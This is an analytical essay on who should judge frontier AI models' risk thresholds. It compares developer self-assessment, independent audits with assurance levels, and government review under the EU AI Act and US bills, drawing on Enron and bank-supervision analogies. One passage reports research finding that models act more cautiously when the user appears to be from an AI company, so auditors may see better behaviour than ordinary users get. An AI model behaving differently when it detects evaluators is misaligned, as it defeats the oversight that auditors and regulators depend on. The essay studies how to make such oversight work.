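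Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted, apparently without the others' agreement. This gives the Trust some leverage, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance decides whether a model is highly capable or a report is significantly redacted.

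In November 2026 it became unclear whether the first condition applied. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that it did not think the model met the research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. But if Anthropic has met the threshold and none of its existing models has, there may be no "highly capable" model to trigger a review, and Anthropic itself would have to decide whether there is one.

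When a review is mandatory, the outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already decided, so a critical review could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic wants reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not yet committed to this.

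About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own policy. The check covers only procedure, so the reviewer can confirm that the chief executive approved the report and that the Trust received it, but does not assess whether the model had crossed a threshold. Enron might have done well on such a check, since its risk department did review proposed deals.

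Anthropic went further than its policy requires when it asked METR to review parts of the August Risk Report before it had declared any model highly capable. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares evaluators who work inside a developer to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, bank supervisors answer to the state, whereas Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily.

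### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI also keeps the decision inside the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it brings in outsiders to test a model's dangerous abilities when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. This gives it more discretion than Anthropic has once both of Anthropic's conditions hold. OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's advice, while Anthropic automatically sends its complete report to 200 people.

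Google DeepMind likewise decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. None of the three companies lets an outsider make the final decision on a threshold. However, Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### The judge's stake in the verdict

The main objection to this view is that developers have a financial stake in their own assessments. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). At that valuation, a threshold judgement that moved the share price by 1% would change the value of shareholders' stock by about $15 billion. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's plan for slowing AI down came from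 the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Developers sometimes rule against their own interests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and delayed it by several weeks. Anthropic declared its research threshold met nine days before its shares went on sale. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In 2024, Anthropic also publicly admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. This error can make a model look less dangerous than it is, though the company thought a large effect was unlikely.

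These decisions support the case for self-assessment, but some of them have other explanations. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so securities law may be part of the explanation. A company in the lead can also pause more easily than one trying to catch up, and Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top is weaker for companies that are behind.

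Defenders of self-assessment reply that the chief executive does not judge alone. At Anthropic, the 200 readers of the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

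An Enron employee who doubted a valuation had to challenge the people who set the profit targets, so a way to bypass such people is an improvement. But the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who also approves the report. Employees who own shares may also be slow to object, because they gain from a favourable judgement, much as Enron's staff gained from high valuations.

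One outside review partly tests whether Anthropic's internal process reached a reasonable answer. METR read a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR thus came close to Anthropic's answer but was less sure of it.

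### The facts on which the view depends

Whether developers should judge their own models depends partly on whether their mistakes tend to favour release. Honest mistakes about risk, like honest mistakes in valuing assets, should include both overestimates and underestimates. If most of a developer's mistakes allow an earlier release, its inside knowledge is not a good reason to let it judge, because a biased judge can use that knowledge to find better excuses.

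Concern for its reputation can deter a developer from judging its own model too leniently if outsiders would discover the error within months, but not if the evidence stays secret or the harm takes years to appear. Internal dissent works faster, provided that employees object before a release and someone with the power to stop it listens.

The argument that developers should judge their own models because they know them best depends on how much an outside evaluator can learn. If, after a few months inside Anthropic, METR's staff can understand its systems nearly as well as its employees do, the developer loses its main advantage as a judge. If they can't, their opinion may be little more than a check of the developer's reasoning, based on evidence the developer selected.

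## The view that independent auditors should check the judgement

How much an outsider can learn about a developer depends mostly on what the developer shows it and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would settle both in advance. Independent experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its systems and practices with set standards.

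Supporters of independent audits accept that developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, so they don't think publishing more would be enough. Someone who reads a system card often can't tell exactly how the developer ran a test, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether anyone softened a bad finding. An auditor could find out, and would be less exposed to groupthink than the developer's own safety staff, who may face pressure to approve a release on schedule. An auditor that works with several developers could also notice when one skips a precaution the others take.

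Private firms and nonprofits would do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with new models. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. The paper has 48 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if audits became routine.

### What an audit would cover

A threshold judgement usually concerns one model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still be wrong about how dangerous the company's work is.

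The auditor might examine a public product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products could have missed the danger. The company might also change its system after the audit, and a new tool or a looser filter can make the same model much more harmful.

A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe on their own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do damage in a larger system that links many small steps. Or the company may protect its public service well but guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

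The auditor would look at all of the company's important models, including unreleased ones. It would check how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could point to an undisclosed training run. It would also study how the company makes decisions, including who writes the safety documents and what incentives they have. Enron's auditor needed a similarly broad view, because checking only the gas contracts would have missed the Raptors.

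### How much confidence an audit gives

An audit could mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
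|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and release decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
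| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model and the training data; the right to examine any system or decision | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring tools or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

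After an AAL-1 audit of Astra, the auditor might report that it found no sign of Critical biological ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun OpenAI's SHP2 test and read the records of how staff set the threshold of 0.60.

Auditors at these two levels mainly catch honest mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-1 they take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2 they gather much more of their own evidence, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit would probably have missed Enron's secret promises to Fastow's partnerships, because the people who made the promises also supplied the documents.

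Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group might include any company that produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly belong in it.

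In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Nobody could yet deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4, the levels at which an auditor could detect determined fraud. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology, though heavy investment might make both possible in 2027.

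### Who would check the auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed American companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but a government would have the final say over its standards. It could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation.

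The body could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion. Many of the body's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay the auditors, though they would prefer someone other than the audited company.

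### How a financial auditor checks an estimate

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* compares AI audits with financial audits. A system card corresponds to a company's financial statements, because in both the company describes itself and an outsider can check the description. A developer's safeguards, security measures and records of computing use correspond to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts.

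The comparison is weaker for standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules that the company did not write. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to serve this purpose. An auditor could say whether OpenAI had applied its own definition of Critical correctly, but would have little basis for judging whether the definition was too lax.

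Accounting also has a standard for auditing figures that can't be checked against a market. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an auditor can test how the company produced an estimate, make an independent estimate, look at later events, or combine these approaches. An auditor could apply all three to some extent to OpenAI's finding that Astra fell below its thresholds for Critical biological ability. OpenAI based that finding partly on an SHP2 score of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

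To test the process, the auditor examines the company's method, data and main assumptions. *AS 2501* directs particular attention to assumptions that rely on unobservable data, are open to manipulation, or change the result a lot when adjusted slightly. The 0.60 threshold is such an assumption. An auditor would read the answers of the 14 outside experts OpenAI surveyed, see how widely they disagreed, and ask whether OpenAI chose 0.60 before or after it knew how well Astra was doing. To check the data, the auditor would confirm that the laboratory measurements were unpublished and that OpenAI had tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability.

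The auditor must also find out why a company changed its method and decide whether the change was appropriate. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because the test software gave hints about the answers. An auditor would want to see evidence for that reason, even though it sounds like a good one.

Some assumptions depend on what the company intends to do, such as keeping a safeguard in place. For these, the auditor considers the company's plans, its means of carrying them out and its record of doing what it said it would. A developer that had recently dropped a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could expect the auditor to question its next one.

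**Making an independent estimate.** The auditor uses some or all of its own methods, data and assumptions, and compares the result with the company's. For Astra, it could run different biology tests or ask its own experts to set the SHP2 threshold, preferably before it sees OpenAI's figure. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff guide from 2025, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

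An independent estimate may be a range. If an auditor decides that the gas contract from the earlier example is worth between $90 million and $110 million, the firm's figure of $98.2 million looks reasonable. A range is less helpful for a threshold judgement, because the answer has to be yes or no. Suppose the auditor's experts put the right SHP2 threshold between 0.35 and 0.65. Astra's score of 0.40 falls within that range, so the auditor could not tell from this test whether OpenAI was right.

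Financial auditors can check a valuation against later events, because they usually finish their work some time after the end of the year they are auditing. If a firm valued a private stake at $100 million in December and sold it for $70 million in February, the auditor would want to know why. Later events count only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the valuation date, and *AS 2501* notes that the more time passes, the more likely it is that conditions have changed.

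This approach suits AI better than finance in one respect. If researchers found a way to raise the same version of Astra from 0.40 to 0.65 six months later, they would have shown that the model had this ability all along, whereas a share price may have fallen because of something new. But this evidence would arrive long after the release, so it could correct only the developer's next judgement. An absence of misuse in those six months would be weak evidence about the model's abilities, since safeguards or luck could also explain it.

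Auditors must look for bias across all of a company's estimates as well as in each one. Auditors of an AI developer would likewise compare its judgements on successive models to see whether the close calls usually favoured release.

### Four kinds of outside check

Developers already let outsiders examine their work, but these checks answer different questions.

A test shows what a model can do under certain conditions. SecureBio and Irregular ran such tests on Astra. Their results can inform a threshold judgement, but an organisation that only runs tests does not have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

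An outsider can instead review the developer's argument about risk. METR did this with Anthropic's August Risk Report. In 2025 outsiders also criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. A reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning without running tests, but may depend heavily on the developer's evidence.

A compliance check, such as the one Anthropic commissions about once a year, shows whether a company followed its own policy or the law. A developer can pass such a check even if its judgement about a risk threshold is badly wrong.

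In an audit opinion, an auditor formally concludes whether a company's claims meet set criteria, states how confident it is, and takes responsibility for the conclusion. The auditor may use all of the other checks as evidence. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They also acknowledged that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

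These differences are easy to miss in a system card. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining what they did.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. At the time of their estimate, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

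Supporters of audits reply that demand for auditors would create a supply of them. Product testing grew into a large industry once retailers, insurers and regulators wanted it, and universities have many researchers with relevant skills. The European think tank interface recommends requiring outside assessments by default and exempting a developer only if a four-week search finds nobody qualified, so that new evaluators can count on customers. This is plausible over several years, but in the short run, as Brundage and colleagues warn, requiring more audits than good auditors can carry out encourages bad audits. Small auditors may also refuse the most dangerous models for fear of lawsuits, so the paper suggests limited legal protection for those who follow accepted practices.

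A more serious problem is that audit methods are immature. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor might therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

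Defenders of audits can rightly answer that developers use the same immature methods, so the weakness of those methods is no reason to prefer a developer's judgement. This doesn't make an auditor's opinion reliable. But when neither side can measure an ability well, an auditor can help by saying so and by stopping the developer from presenting a guess as a finding.

Developers also worry about leaks. An auditor with deep access could expose model weights or research plans, and one that works for several developers could carry secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without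 either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

However, tighter security can make an audit worse if it keeps the auditor away from the people who know where the problems are. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff.

The last objection is that an audit may give false comfort. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but the public often believes they guarantee that there is no fraud. Even experienced auditors are known to struggle with estimates. According to Compliance Week, PCAOB inspectors criticised the big audit firms' work on estimates so often that the board rewrote its rules, resulting in *AS 2501*.

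The assurance levels partly address this. The auditor would state the level of its audit, list what it could not examine, and withdraw its conclusion when the model or its safeguards changed. This would help an insurer or regulator who reads the whole report, but it would help customers less if the developer told them only that it had passed an audit.

### What the law requires

The most detailed official rules on outside assessment are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission (2025) published the Code's safety chapter in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act and, according to the Commission, more legal certainty than other methods. Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

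A developer that signs the Code must have independent outsiders test its model for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must not depend on the developer financially or in their operations or management. The developer must give them enough computing power, access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The developer may not store or analyse the outsiders' test questions or results without their permission.

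A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, so a developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify. The second is when the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, the developer makes that decision itself, so the Code requires outside testing but does not require an audit opinion on the threshold judgement.

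As of early December 2026, no law in force appears to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Illinois will be the first American state to require one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but annual audits are not required until January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

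Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost a developer at least as much as a first fine, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

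California has started by regulating the auditors. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, fearing they would conflict with national and international standards still under development.

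California's audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. In Illinois, the auditor also checks compliance, so a clean report would not necessarily mean that the auditor agreed with the developer's threshold judgements.

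## The view that public authorities should decide

An auditor can conclude that a developer's threshold judgement is wrong, but the developer can usually release the model anyway. Some critics of self-assessment therefore want a public authority to make the final decision. Such an authority can demand evidence, fine a company that withholds it and, if the law allows, keep a dangerous model off the market.

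In a September 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate's leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory independent audits to supplement public authority.

Another argument concerns the burden of proof. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that outside testing lets a developer go ahead until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. An authority that has to approve each model can instead make the developer show that the model is safe enough. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. If experts can't agree whether the right SHP2 threshold is above or below Astra's score, nobody can use this test to prove that the model is dangerous or that it is harmless, so the decision goes against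 whoever has to supply the proof.

### How often developers respond to outside findings

Four researchers looked for public evidence that developers act on what outside evaluators find. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), draws on 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 findings.

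The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks treat as a possible hazard. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said that the finding had prompted it.

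Governments rarely forced the issue either. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes cases where companies acted without saying so. A developer may fix a flaw quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or strengthen its safeguards after an evaluator's tests without saying which test persuaded it. The share of findings that developers ignored could therefore be much lower. But a published response does not prove that the fix worked.

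The study also can't show that public authorities would do better. Few of them had any power over frontier models in those years, and the EU gained its enforcement powers only in the last month the study covers. A fairer test would compare these findings with similar findings that companies were legally required to answer.

But the silence is a problem even if many companies did act, because outsiders can't tell which flaws remain. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its response and its reasons, and send them to the outside verifier and the public body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system and check that the fix had not broken something else. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses in some current arrangements that let a developer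 withhold an assessor's adverse findings from the public, who learn only that a review took place.

### How supervisors approve a bank's own risk model

Bank supervisors have long had the kind of power that advocates of this view want public authorities to have. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that its owners bear losses before its depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Basel II, an agreement that banking supervisors from the main financial centres published in 2004, let a bank measure risk with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approved, with its own model.

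Under the standard formula, a bank with $100 billion of ordinary home loans counted them at 35% of their value and needed capital of at least 8% of the result, or $2.8 billion. If the bank's own risk model put the figure at 15% instead of 35%, the bank needed only $1.2 billion and could lend the other $1.6 billion or pay it out to shareholders. So a bank gains from a low estimate of risk, just as a developer gains from finding that its AI model is below a threshold.

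The supervisor therefore examines the model before the bank may use it. Its specialists check the data, the method and whether the bank uses the same model to decide whom to lend to. A bank that kept separate estimates for its supervisor and its own decisions would fail the examination. In the United States, a bank also had to run its model alongside the existing rules for at least four consecutive quarters. Enron had resisted a similar trial when the SEC's staff suggested one.

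A bank also needs fresh permission for a major change to its model. If the model turns out to be weak, the supervisor can demand extra capital or withdraw its approval and make the bank go back to the standard formula.

The largest American banks have resident examiners, who work on the premises all year. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal supervisor, had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, whereas METR sees Anthropic's by invitation. When examiners find a serious weakness, the bank has to commit to a plan for fixing it, and they come back to check. They keep most of their findings confidential, but the bank still has to respond to them.

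These powers can change a bank's risk figures. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank investigated internal models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 deficiencies. Its review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors calculate required capital, by about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, that comes to about €22 billion of extra required capital.

A bank can keep lending under a standard formula after its supervisor rejects its model, but an AI authority would have no such formula to apply. If it rejected a developer's threshold judgement, it would have to delay the release, limit it to certain users or demand stronger safeguards. A mistaken rejection could therefore do more harm than it does in banking.

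### What the EU AI Office can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

To evaluate a model, the Office may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Corrective measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Under the Act, these are "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €600 million.

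However, the developer still makes the threshold judgement and can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office can step in if it disagrees, but Martino Lena argues that it has to enforce rules whose key terms developers partly define. Under the Code of Practice, for example, developers are expected to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but what counts as an adequate justification is open to argument.

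When OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another developer could count refusals differently and report a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, so that it can compare companies and question the outliers. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers.

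### American review without a law

The US government already influences frontier model releases, though Congress has not passed a law for that purpose. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

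Compliance with the order is voluntary, but OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that government approval had become a formal practice.

It was unclear who was judging these models or by what standard. The administration had still not published its framework by October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked which officials evaluate a model's risk and what legal authority they would use to restrict it. House members had already asked what standard of evidence the Commerce Department applied in a decision on export controls for frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep.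 Liccardo.

The White House followed with a second executive order and the industry accord in September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

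### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had introduced three proposals that would write this kind of review into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who tests a model and whether the developer needs permission to release it.

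| | Who makes the threshold judgement? | Who can overrule the developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | The AI Office | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with a licensed verifier assessing its safeguards | The Commerce Secretary | Original bill sent to House committees on July 23; its Democratic sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, relying on independent verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
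| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, using government standards | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

Under the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each developer would write its own thresholds into a safety framework. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable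 level.

"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that is optimistic about the benefits can therefore justify a larger risk, and nobody can check its forecast when the model is released, just as nobody could check Enron's forecasts of energy savings.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new written finding. The developer can ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

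Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to a bank supervisor's approval of a risk model. Schiff had argued in September that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

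The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct role. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, like resident bank examiners, and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the developer's research. "No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Another sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

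The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### Why an authority might judge badly

Governments may not know enough to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for federal rules because the proposed severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives the same reason for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests.

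Supporters of public authority can reply that a supervisor doesn't need to know more than the firm, because it can withhold approval until the firm produces better evidence. Bank supervisors, for example, seldom build the models they approve. But a supervisor still needs enough experts to recognise a weak argument, and such experts are scarce. The SAFE AI Act would require the most experts, because it would put government evaluators in every company it covers.

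Approval can also be slow. The American rule on banks' own models took effect in 2008, but the first eight banking groups did not complete their trial runs until 2014, partly because regulators rewrote the rules after the financial crisis. Several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time. Under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A fixed deadline, such as the 30 days in the June executive order, would limit the delay to each release. OpenAI voluntarily delayed Astra by several weeks, so a review of that length would not be disproportionate.

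Companies may also shape the rules meant to restrain them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the draft seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

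This is a real danger, but leaving the decision to developers would give them even more influence over it. Private verifiers also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

Political pressure may be harder to deal with. Officials could approve a model too quickly to help an American company stay ahead, or hold one back to punish a company they dislike. Amodei lists a clash with the Department of War among the costly stands Anthropic has taken, and a government in such a dispute could use release decisions as leverage. In August, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) criticised the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards. Trahan called the current arrangement "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess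 push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

Trahan sees this as a reason to pass a law. Written findings, expiry dates and court review make it harder to block a model for political reasons. They offer less protection against lax approval, because a developer that gets a favourable decision has no reason to go to court.

Bank supervisors were often lax before 2008. On June 29, 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority told Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, that it could use its own risk models. The bank expected to need less capital and raised its interim dividend by about 30% in July. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow from other institutions, not because its borrowers had stopped paying, so its risk models were not the direct cause. But the supervisor had let the bank plan a larger payout to shareholders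 just before it ran short of money.

The SEC did no better with the investment banks. In 2004 it let the largest ones apply to use their own models to calculate their capital if they accepted its supervision. Its inspector general later found that the SEC had approved Bear Stearns before it finished inspecting the bank, and that staff had noticed the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities and shortcomings in its risk management but had not made it reduce the risk. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. That September the SEC's chairman closed the programme, saying that voluntary regulation did not work.

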